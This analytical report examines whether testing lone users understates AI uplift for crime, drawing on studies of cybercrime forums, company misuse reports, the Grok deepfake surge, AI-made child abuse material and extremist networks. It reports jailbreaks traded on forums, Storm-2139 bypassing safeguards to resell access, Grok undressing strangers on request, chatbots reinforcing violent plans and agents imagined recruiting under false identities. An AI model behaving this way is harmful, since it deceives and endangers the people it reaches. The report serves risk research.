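If AI could do every step of an attack, the lone attacker would gain the most, because he wouldn't have to find anyone to help. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from the news site Transformer, notes that people motivated to commit terrorism rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. A network can introduce a motivated person to a skilled one, but the skilled person must also be willing to help, a condition that a chatbot with failed safeguards removes.

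People who work in laboratories learn partly by watching and by correcting small mistakes, and they can't put everything they know into text. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists this tacit knowledge among the reasons it is hard to measure how much AI increases biological capability. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain of steps, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, and not just the information a model can provide.

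A friend who can only send text has much the same difficulty teaching a manual skill as a chatbot does. Peers have a clear advantage when they meet in person, watch on video or supply materials, as Daniel Park allegedly did before the Palm Springs bombing. In those cases, AI and peers would probably help with different steps, so their effects would add up. For crimes committed entirely on a computer, such as account theft, more of the know-how can be explained in text, so AI is more likely to replace peers' explanations.

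### Toy example: keeping a secret

Suppose everyone in a group knows of a plan, and each person has an independent 3% chance of exposing it by boasting, making a mistake or informing the police. The chance that it stays secret is 0.97 for one person, 0.97⁵ or about 0.86 for five, and 0.97⁵⁰ or about 0.22 for fifty. To match the overall chance of success of one person working alone, a group of fifty would have to be more than four times as likely to succeed when its plan stays secret.

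The 3% covers the whole life of the plan. If it were 3% a month for each member, a group of five would have only a 40% chance of keeping a plan secret for six months. The risks may not be independent, since a single undercover officer can expose everybody, and people who have seen a friend arrested may become more careful. A group can limit the damage by telling only those who need to know. Exposure stops a plan only if somebody takes it seriously and acts in time.

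Members may misjudge their risk of arrest. *Incentives for Collective Deviance* (McGloin and Thomas, 2016) found, in samples of 396 and 263 students, that larger groups made an offence seem less risky and more rewarding. Yet studies that McGloin and colleagues cite found that robberies by several people were more likely to lead to an arrest. A group may therefore attract people by making a crime feel safer while making arrest more likely.

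AI can also make a plan easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people who need to know about it. If a chatbot replaced four helpers without changing the chance that the plan worked, the chance of keeping it secret would rise from 0.86 to 0.97, an increase of about 13%. An uplift trial would show no improvement, because the work would be no better than before. This supports the developers' focus on lone attackers, although a chatbot that reports suspicious users would cancel some of the gain in secrecy.

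### Communities as the unit

Real networks consist of many groups that link up and break apart. *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2024) models this by treating each online community, such as a Telegram channel or a Facebook page, as a single unit. A community counts as a bad actor if at least two of its 20 most recent posts contained hate speech, extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism. Such communities gradually link into clusters, which occasionally break up, perhaps because moderators step in.

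In the sharing example, the number of people who get a working method depends on how they are linked. If the 200 people belong to ten separate groups of 20, each group has a 33% chance of finding a method, and on average about 66 people get one, compared with 196 when all 200 share with each other. If two of the groups link up, the chance for their members rises to 55%. A platform that breaks links between groups could therefore reduce uplift without changing the AI model or anybody's skill.

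Johnson and colleagues predicted that bad actors would be using AI for attacks almost daily by the middle of 2024. They called their estimates crude because they had no reliable data on such attacks and instead relied on the pattern of automated attacks on financial markets and cyberattacks on American infrastructure. They also expected bad actors to prefer GPT-2, an old model that runs on a laptop without filters, but that expectation is badly outdated because people can now download far more capable models. Their forecast mostly concerned the mass production of hateful or misleading posts, so it is of little use for predicting extortion or violence.

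The study of online networks didn't model whether an individual's crime would succeed, and McGloin and colleagues didn't ask students about AI, so neither study gives developers a number to use in a formula for expected harm. But the studies show that researchers can systematically study influence between people with surveys and links between groups with maps of online networks.

### When a test on individuals misleads

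The table combines the baseline and secrecy examples. The last column shows how many percentage points AI adds to the chance that an attempt both works and stays secret.

| Who makes the attempt | Success without AI | Success with AI | Chance of staying secret | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated novice | 1% | 5% | 0.97 | 3.9 points |
| Group of five, AI replaces peers' help | 8% | 10% | 0.86 | 1.7 points |
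| Group of five, AI adds to peers' help | 8% | 30% | 0.86 | 18.9 points |
| Group of fifty, AI replaces peers' help | 8% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.4 points |
| Group of fifty, AI adds to peers' help | 8% | 30% | 0.22 | 4.8 points |

Testing a novice who works alone greatly understates how much AI helps a small group whose members help with different steps. It overstates how much AI adds when peers already provide the same help, especially when fifty people would have to keep quiet. When AI adds to a large group's help rather than duplicating it, these two errors nearly cancel out, so the test is roughly right by coincidence.

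All of this assumes a fixed number of attempts. In the group of five where AI only replaces peers' help, about 25% more attempts would raise AI's effect to the isolated novice's 3.9 points. The number of attempts can therefore matter more than whether AI replaces peers' help, and it is also the quantity with the least evidence.

Tests on individuals are therefore most likely to understate the risk from crimes that are easy to repeat and copy and that still work after some exposure, such as account theft, fraud and online extortion. They are more likely to overstate it for a plan that one leak would ruin, or when the attackers' friends already have the information the model would provide. A developer could overestimate how much its model improves each attempt by a fraud group and also underestimate how many more attempts the same group will make.

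## What cybercrime groups have done with AI

Cybercrime offers the best check on these predictions. Hackers and fraudsters have discussed AI on underground forums since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI companies have published accounts of criminals who misused their models. If AI makes up for a beginner's lack of skill, some beginners should be describing crimes they couldn't have managed before. If methods that work spread among peers, forum members should be trading prompts and tools. If AI mostly helps existing offenders do more, they should each be attacking more targets, even if nobody has learned much.

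Researchers who read cybercrime forums found a lot of curiosity about AI, a fair amount of disappointment with it and many small scams. The companies, by contrast, describe single operators attacking dozens of organisations.

### What the forum researchers collected

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT" and "Claude". They found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. They later added 575 threads from a sample that runs to July 2026. The title names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person can run what amounts to an automated criminal gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

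The Cambridge archive covers forums that anyone can join. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also had access to forums that vet their members or require an invitation. They analysed 163 conversations from the first seven months of 2025, with 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. They rated about 40% of the conversations as technically basic and 32% as advanced, so the contributors were not all novices.

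For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine hacking and fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions. The posts and comments date from February 2018 to January 2026.

### What beginners gained

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety limits. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about the future. People who could already program got more out of ordinary chatbots, mainly by saving time on routine code, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. One user warned that without such knowledge "you won't know what part of the code broke".

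The researchers based this conclusion on their own reading rather than a count. They had asked an AI model to label threads in which somebody overcame a barrier, but its labels were almost always wrong, so they can't say what share of beginners benefited.

The effect was small partly because beginners seldom needed to write code. Ready-made scripts and instructions circulate on the same forums, cheaply or for free. A chatbot that writes mediocre scripts adds little for people who can already get working ones from their peers. AI mostly replaced the help that peers were giving.

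In some communities, concern for status also discouraged people from using AI tools. Experienced members often mocked beginners who posted AI-written attempts at malware. On the forums most devoted to coding, many members claim to recognise AI-written code, and using it remains controversial because they value craft. A community that admires skill can therefore make people embarrassed to use a tool, although proponents of the community argument usually treat applause as speeding up its use.

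Chatbots also did not replace the company of other hackers. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued belonging to the community as much as the knowledge they got from it, which fits Holt's account of how hackers learn. One member complained about AI-generated posts because he came to the forum "for human interaction". This is some evidence against Klempner's idea that a chatbot can stand in for a human mentor, but anyone who was happy to use a chatbot instead would have stopped posting and so would be missing from the data.

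Starting in January 2026, large numbers of forum members took up Claude for programming, as legitimate software companies were doing. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. AI had probably helped some of them complete software they would otherwise have abandoned, but a lack of software wasn't what had kept them from earning a living by crime.

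### Which criminals talk about AI

Sundriyal and colleagues found 1,102 posts and comments on Dread that mentioned AI, or 0.3% of the total. They sorted the nine communities they studied into six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds.

| Stage | Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
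| Data acquisition | Stolen payment cards | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | False documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month after it. The banking community first mentioned AI 18 months after the release, and the laundering community did so after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has entered the early, knowledge-building stages of fraud but has barely reached the stages where criminals take and launder money.

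The table fits at least as well with a simpler description, that hackers talk about AI and fraudsters mostly don't. People who discuss false documents, a late stage, mention AI about as often as people who discuss fraud methods, an early one. They mention it twice as often as people who discuss stolen cards. If the last two communities had mentioned AI as often as the average community outside hacking, they would have produced about 24 mentions instead of eight. That gap is probably not due to chance, but it is only 16 posts in eight years.

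Mentioning AI is also different from using it. A launderer who has a chatbot draft a letter to a bank has no particular reason to tell anyone, and a hacker may discuss a new model for weeks without using it in a crime.

The Dread data are more useful for judging how a method could spread. Nearly 72% of the 50,761 users took part in only one stage. The 8.8% who took part in three or more wrote almost half of all posts and comments and typically stayed active for 206 days. The typical user outside that minority was active for less than a day. A forum like this is closer to a few thousand regulars and many brief visitors than to a chat group of 200 people who all see one another's discoveries. A new method would depend on the regulars to carry it from one community to another.

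### Shared, sold and distrusted

Dupont and colleagues found that members shared ready-to-copy jailbreak prompts, general advice on writing new ones, and links to academic papers on the subject. But in the Cambridge archive, jailbreaks for mainstream models became hard to find after late 2024, and they usually worked for only a few days or a week. This supports Clymer and colleagues' assumption that developers can quickly fix a vulnerability once it is shared publicly. Some users moved to models they could run on their own computers, where no company could fix the jailbreak, but found these models slower and less capable.

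Hughes and colleagues found hardly any collaboration on better prompts for crime, beyond jailbreaking. They had expected to find groups working together on such prompts, as hobbyists do for AI art.

The market for criminal chatbots was crowded, and the products were generally poor. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 products mentioned in 50 conversations, only six of them more than twice. Many sellers had apparently only renamed a jailbroken mainstream model. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Stolen or fraudulent access to ordinary AI services was easier to price. One seller asked $80 for an account with a subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

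Forum members worried that a criminal AI service might be a scam, a police trap or a way to steal its customers' data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their login details for resale. Although members of a criminal community may teach one another, such theft among them slows the spread of tools in a way that none of the simple models of sharing accounted for.

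Storm-2139 was a more effective seller. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, its members used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access with detailed instructions for making illicit material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft began legal action against ten unidentified people in December 2024. It said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it was naming the main developers of the tools in an amended complaint.

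A customer of Storm-2139 didn't have to find a jailbreak, steal an account or work out what to type. Testing that customer alone on the normal, protected service would have missed nearly all of the help available to them. The case is good evidence that a few skilled people can pass on access to many unskilled ones. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the community argument, because the customers paid for a service and didn't need other people's approval. They also got help with abusive images, so the case is weak evidence about whether a novice could buy the ability to break into a company.

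### The operations that companies caught

Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless they pay. The affiliates appeared to work separately, with their own tools and routines. But Anthropic judged them part of one operation because they had the same aims and followed the same sequence of steps, from collecting credentials to extortion.

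One affiliate ran an automated search of 1.8 million phone apps for credentials developers had left exposed. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

The separate tools are a little surprising if peers are supposed to spread whatever works. The affiliates may have shared tools where Anthropic couldn't see. Or AI may have made tools so easy to build that affiliates no longer need to borrow them. In that case, AI would weaken one of the practical ties within a criminal group, even as it made each member more productive. Anthropic doesn't report whether the affiliates encouraged or competed with one another, so we can't tell from this case whether the group made them more ambitious.

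Some attackers seem to have worked alone. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search service that exposed the names of people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says campaigns like the hacktivist's would previously have required a team. A Russian-speaking extortionist found an attack that worked against one AI company and tried versions of it on about thirty such companies in four days.

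That supports the developers' habit of testing what one person can do with a model. But both operators relied on strangers, even though they had no visible accomplices. They used attack software that other people had made public, and the hacktivist also used stolen AI access for a month.

A case described by Neves comes closest to showing that AI can make up for missing skill. A small group of hackers without state support used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. Researchers considered them relatively unskilled for attackers of this kind, although they knew something about cybersecurity.

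### Skill and orchestration

Guru and colleagues studied a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

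Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation in the other components. Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous users are distinguished much more by orchestration than by skill. Orchestration means connecting AI agents and other software so that they carry out many stages of an attack with little supervision.

Their evidence against skill is stronger than their evidence for orchestration, which they didn't measure across all 832 accounts. They rely heavily on one espionage campaign that scored the maximum of 100, even though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network after a break-in averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. But the score partly reflects how much the model contributed, so people who hand more of the attack to AI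 will tend to score higher anyway.

If the finding is right, though, it matters for the community argument, because peers can share orchestration software with a beginner in minutes, even if they can't teach him the hacking skills that take years to acquire. Anthropic reports that public attack software already provides much of what a suspected state-sponsored group had used in 2025.

### Why the accounts differ

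Forum users have reasons both to exaggerate and to keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues point out that skilled offenders may withhold their most valuable knowledge, and that some supposed criminals are undercover security analysts. Hughes and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that real gains would normally produce a market in guides and tools, and they found little sign of one. This argument is reasonable for beginners, who need such guides, but less convincing for skilled groups that work in private channels. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram.

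Company reports may make criminal use of AI look more serious than it is. Each company sees only its own users, and Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because investigators knew enough about them to classify their activity, which probably favours frequent users over people who tried something once and gave up. Security firms also have a commercial reason to present a few experiments as a major trend.

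Both kinds of evidence can be accurate if AI has greatly helped a small minority. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and AI lets ten of them each attack 40 targets a year instead of four, while the others gain nothing. A researcher who picked 100 members at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all ten, and would correctly report that the typical member had gained nothing. An AI company that caught two of the ten would also be right to report a tenfold increase in the number of targets they attacked.

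Some of the disagreement may arise because the sources cover different periods. Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, and the latest Cambridge threads date from July 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, after the forum researchers' data end.

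### More offenders, more attempts or more success

The best-supported change is that people who were already willing to offend, and had at least some skill, now make more attempts. The NCSC says AI has made attackers faster and more persistent, increased their scale and lowered their costs. It adds that the weaknesses they exploit aren't new, and that the tools their AI agents use offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but probably not attackers' goals. The extortionist who tried about thirty companies in four days fits this description. However, a rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't necessarily a rise in total attacks, since some of these people would have attacked without AI.

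The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study expected infrastructure needs and the risk of detection to limit how many attempts each attacker makes. Stolen AI access weakens both limits, because someone else pays for the computing and the activity appears to come from the account's owner. Volume uplift, the increase in the total number of attacks, may therefore come more from existing attackers making more attempts than from new attackers.

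More attempts don't always mean more harm. In some low-profit schemes, AI seems to have increased the number of attempts while reducing what each one earns. Forum members who run spam websites complain that their income has fallen, and they use AI to produce still more pages to make up for it. Romance scammers say victims have become suspicious of automated messages. When members discussed earning money from AI-generated influencers, one bet that if 5,000 people copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

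Moderate evidence suggests that AI also helps skilled people succeed more often. They save time on code, and some intruders went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's systems in about three hours. But working faster doesn't necessarily mean succeeding more often. The hacktivist got into at least a third of the organisations targeted, and nobody knows what that share would have been without AI.

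The evidence that AI has increased the number of offenders is the weakest. Guru and colleagues say that more attackers are using AI, but their figures measure the share of banned accounts with higher scores, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The forum researchers found little sign that AI had helped beginners enter cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI might instead add offenders if some programmers who lose their jobs to it turn to crime. Worries about jobs became much more common on the forums from the middle of 2025, but the researchers describe programmers turning to crime as a future possibility, not something they have observed.

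Communities and markets have clearly helped to supply stolen accounts, jailbreaks and attack software, which make further attempts cheaper. None of these researchers or companies measured whether praise or rivalry made anyone attack more often. Cheaper labour alone could explain the increase in attempts, which would then have happened even without an audience.

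## What sexual abuse and violence networks have done with AI

Most hackers who benefited much from AI could already program. Faking a nude picture of a classmate takes no such skill, and on some forums making these pictures earns people a reputation. The community argument should therefore be strong here, if researchers can separate the influence of other people from the effect of having an easy tool.

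### Fake nudes on request

Nudification uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image without that person's consent. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 services that need only an uploaded photograph, and more than 1,700 paid services that make fakes to order. Mainstream companies help keep such sites running. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let visitors sign in through Google.

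Other users download AI models that somebody has adapted to imitate a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 of these models, with just under 15 million downloads in total. Of the 2,000 or so it examined closely, 96% targeted women. Most were on the model-sharing site Civitai, where users could also post a bounty for something they wanted made. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) identified 323 bounties for deepfakes of real people, including 289 that targeted women, but classed only 24 as not safe for work.

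AI has mostly helped people with some skill attempt more cybercrime, but in these networks it lets people with no skill make fakes they couldn't make themselves before. How much AI adds still depends on the baseline, because such people were asking strangers to make fakes with Photoshop long before they could ask an AI model.

People still ask strangers to make sexual fakes for them. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board for sexual requests, over 41 days in early 2026. They found 16,876 requests and 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. Typically, a requester posts a photograph, and someone known on the board as a "wizard" may reply with a fake. The researchers matched replies to about 23% of requests, but the true share is probably higher because the matching relied on recognising faces.

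Three quarters of the requests targeted people who weren't celebrities. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from the same board and found that requesters often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. Cui and colleagues conclude that nudification has shifted towards ordinary people, who accounted for 56% of the fakes on the board but 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that gap arises because the earlier research drew heavily on MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only celebrities as targets.

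The wizards seem to want recognition, money or both. Some built a reputation by answering requests often, and others used free work on the board to advertise paid commissions elsewhere. Six of the ten most active wizards opened threads with rules about whom they would accept as a target. Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which made her easier to identify and made the requester more involved in the abuse. Of the 61 regular wizards, 17 also gave technical advice, so some people who ask for fakes could later make their own.

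Cui and colleagues call these 61 people the architects of the board, but the 61 posted only 21% of the fakes. Anonymous users wrote 91% of all posts, so the number of people who made the rest is unknown. Requests peaked when the most prolific wizard opened new threads, and the researchers infer that a visible wizard creates demand. But requests would also have peaked then if people who already wanted a fake had been waiting for someone reliable. In that case, the wizard would have increased the number of fakes without creating demand for them.

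The closure of MrDeepFakes provides partial evidence on whether shutting down a community reduces this kind of abuse. The site had more than 650,000 users, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count showing that only 1,880 had posted images or videos. It shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish people's intimate images without their consent, including AI-made ones. The researchers compared activity in the deepfake sections of three other forums with the level they expected based on those forums' other pornographic sections. 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. A second forum had about 740 more posts and 110 more newly active contributors a week.

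Activity on the second forum had started to rise before the vote, and better AI tools could have produced the same pattern even if no users had migrated. The study is therefore good evidence that the closure and the new law didn't suppress deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. It also counted posts instead of tracking individual users, so it can't show whether former MrDeepFakes members made fewer fakes after losing their community.

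### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Grok has its own account on X, so a user can reply to a stranger's photograph with a request to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that people used to need a tool, a photograph, somewhere private to make the fake and somewhere else to publish it. On X, a user could make and publish the fake with a single reply to the photograph.

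xAI introduced image editing on X in December 2025, and requests to undress people increased during the month. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), X limited image generation on the platform to paying users. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12. On January 15, X announced that it had taken measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of real people.

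Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 and estimated just over three million sexualised images, but it also counted men and children and covered 11 days instead of nine. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

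Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a third estimate, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 suggestive or nudified images an hour over one day. The estimates of 1.8 million and three million images work out at about 8,300 and 11,400 an hour, so the highest of the three estimates is less than twice the lowest. All three measure the number of sexual images and don't show how many people had refused consent.

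The table adds two measurements by AI Forensics, the European non-profit that published *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and one from the study by Fontana and colleagues.

| Period | Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25 to January 1 | AI Forensics | Images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| December 29 to January 8 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
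| December 31 to January 8 | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| January 13 to 14 | AI Forensics | Images showing people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| February 19 to March 27 | Fontana and colleagues | Image conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

The restrictions had a large effect on X itself. Before them, verified users had made 22% of the images. If those users carried on at the same rate and everyone else stopped, the paywall alone would have cut the total by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53% to under 10%. The paywall doesn't obviously explain that drop, which suggests that X had also changed what Grok would generate. Together, the two changes would have reduced the number of images showing people in minimal attire to about 4%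 of the original number.

The 3% figure for February and March is based on a much narrower definition, so comparing it directly with the January figures would exaggerate the fall. Fontana and colleagues couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Even if all of those images had been abusive, the share would have stayed below 6%. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem continued.

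### Imitation or ease of use

Ease of use explains why this happened on Grok. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked without any trick to get round the safeguards. Rival chatbots, including ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, refused similar requests from Reuters reporters. But ease of use doesn't explain why the number of images rose fourteenfold from December 31, because people had already been making such requests earlier in the month.

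Musk's post may have set off the surge by showing people that it was acceptable to ask for these images, or by telling millions of users that the feature existed. Only the first kind of influence matters to the community argument, since the second would be closer to advertising. The number of images posted can't be used to tell which it was.

There are signs that users copied one another. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, analysed 1,625 requests from a single hour on January 7 and found that more than half used repeated or similar wording. Requests aimed at men also suggested that people were joining in to humiliate the same targets. However, the researchers collected the requests by keyword, which would tend to pick up similar wording, and many people could think of a phrase as short as "put her in a bikini" on their own.

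Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) describes threads in which one user asked for a picture of a celebrity in swimwear and others then asked for more explicit versions of it. The company thought this suggested "collaboration and competition". It resembles the way 764 members try to outdo one another, though it is much less violent. But Copyleaks sells software that detects AI images, and it didn't say how many threads developed this way.

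Imitation probably affected the timing and size of the surge a good deal, but nobody has measured how much. X could measure this by comparing users who happened to see such a request in their feed with similar users who didn't. If those who saw one were much more likely to make their own request, imitation would be the better explanation, especially if they already knew that Grok could edit photographs.

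By February, a few persistent users were requesting much of the abuse that remained on X. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine of them accounted for 20%. The restrictions may have driven away casual imitators and left the most determined users, but there is no comparable count of users from early January to confirm this.

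Testing people one at a time could still have helped in the Grok episode. A single tester could have found in a few minutes that Grok would undress strangers, and xAI could have fixed the problem without any theory of online communities. But that tester couldn't have predicted whether people would make 300,000 images in nine days or more than four million.

### AI-made child sexual abuse material

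The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that it assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose by 26,385% to 3,443, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), which implies that the IWF had found only about 13 the year before. Together, these figures imply that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, so the main change was a shift to video.

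According to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026), 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most serious category in British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

These figures all measure what the IWF found, which depends on what people report and where analysts look. The number of reports containing AI-made material rose from 193 to 491, much faster than the number of images and videos did, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI-made material was still a fairly small share of what the IWF saw, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026).

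Offenders exchange tools and advice as well as images. Britain has announced an offence of possessing, supplying or modifying AI models adapted to make abuse material, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says new British measures also target the guidance offenders use. Lawmakers would have little reason to ban guidance that nobody shared. But a ban doesn't show how many beginners the guidance has helped, or whether they could have used an ordinary online service instead.

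The main suspect in one of the first police operations against AI-made child abuse material, in February 2025, was a Danish man who made the material himself and ran the platform that distributed it. Users made a "symbolic online payment" for access, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Two dozen arrested for distributing AI-generated child abuse images*. Police from 19 countries identified nearly 300 users, and a second operation in July 2026 led to 28 arrests in seven European countries, according to *Abuse at scale* by the organised crime research group GI-TOC.

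One person's work could reach many people who might never have learned to make such material, as on 4chan's request board. The Danish suspect's symbolic fee suggests that profit wasn't his main motive. He may have wanted admiration, but he could also have used the fee to screen new members. Europol's director said that people with criminal intent could produce these images even without deep technical knowledge (Proto Thema's *Europol* (2025)). If so, viewers may come to depend less on makers like the Danish suspect.

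AI may also have increased the number of offenders. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which helps people stop viewing abuse images, said the number of people using AI to view and make them had doubled in a year (The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026)). Some of those people may already have been offending with other material before they switched to AI.

These figures can't show whether synthetic material leads people to abuse children in person. The IWF says viewers may progress to contact abuse, and GI-TOC argues that synthetic material could attract new offenders and increase demand for real abuse. Synthetic material could also conceivably reduce abuse if some people use it as a substitute.

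Suppose police arrest 100 people who have synthetic material and discover that 20 of them have also abused a child. The material may have led some of the 20 to do it, or all of them may have abused a child before they ever saw it. Without the material, the number might even have been 25. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether the abuse or the material came first, and how often similar people without the material commit contact offences. Synthetic material can harm children whether or not it leads to contact offences, because some of it depicts real children. The IWF recognises some AI-made images because the victim says they are fake.

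### 764 and other violent networks

Warnings about AI and violent networks are easier to find than confirmed cases. *Prosecuting 764*, a brief on American federal cases, cites a March 2026 letter in which the FBI warned of a sharp increase in 764's activity. None of the tactics described in the letter requires AI.

In June and July 2026, investigators from nine countries worked to disrupt the Com's propaganda and find new leads. Europol (2026) reports that they referred about 4,340 web addresses, but that count doesn't show how members made the material. Neves describes hackers passing on knowledge of AI to violent extremists, which makes it plausible that members of the Com use AI for extortion or propaganda but doesn't establish how often they do.

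AI-made images may be less useful to 764 than to a nudification forum, because 764 gives status in return for proof that somebody has really suffered, which even a convincing fake can't provide. If members can no longer trust recordings, fakes could weaken this reward system. They could also increase the harm if groups respond by demanding live broadcasts or attacks that appear in the news.

Better-documented cases involve people who talked to a chatbot before planning violence or pledging support for a violent group. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who became romantically attached to a chatbot that reinforced his wish to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots strengthened these people's existing beliefs but weren't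 the main source of their radicalisation.

Extremist organisations have used AI mainly for propaganda. Islamic State has used deepfake newsreaders to broadcast in several languages, and one of its media outlets appears to have used AI in 2023 to transcribe and translate an announcement about a new leader. Translation could help the group recruit people it couldn't previously reach, but Yeo gives no evidence that anyone joined or attacked because of it.

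### AI agents as recruiters

Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State in Syria, won followers through informal conversations on Facebook and Telegram, and reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in a 2016 attack on a bar in Malaysia. Yeo argues that AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, could do similar work with far more people than a human recruiter can get to know. They could look for vulnerable people, approach them under false identities, keep up a personal conversation with each one and steer them towards private extremist groups. Yeo thinks even a lone actor could now deploy such a system.

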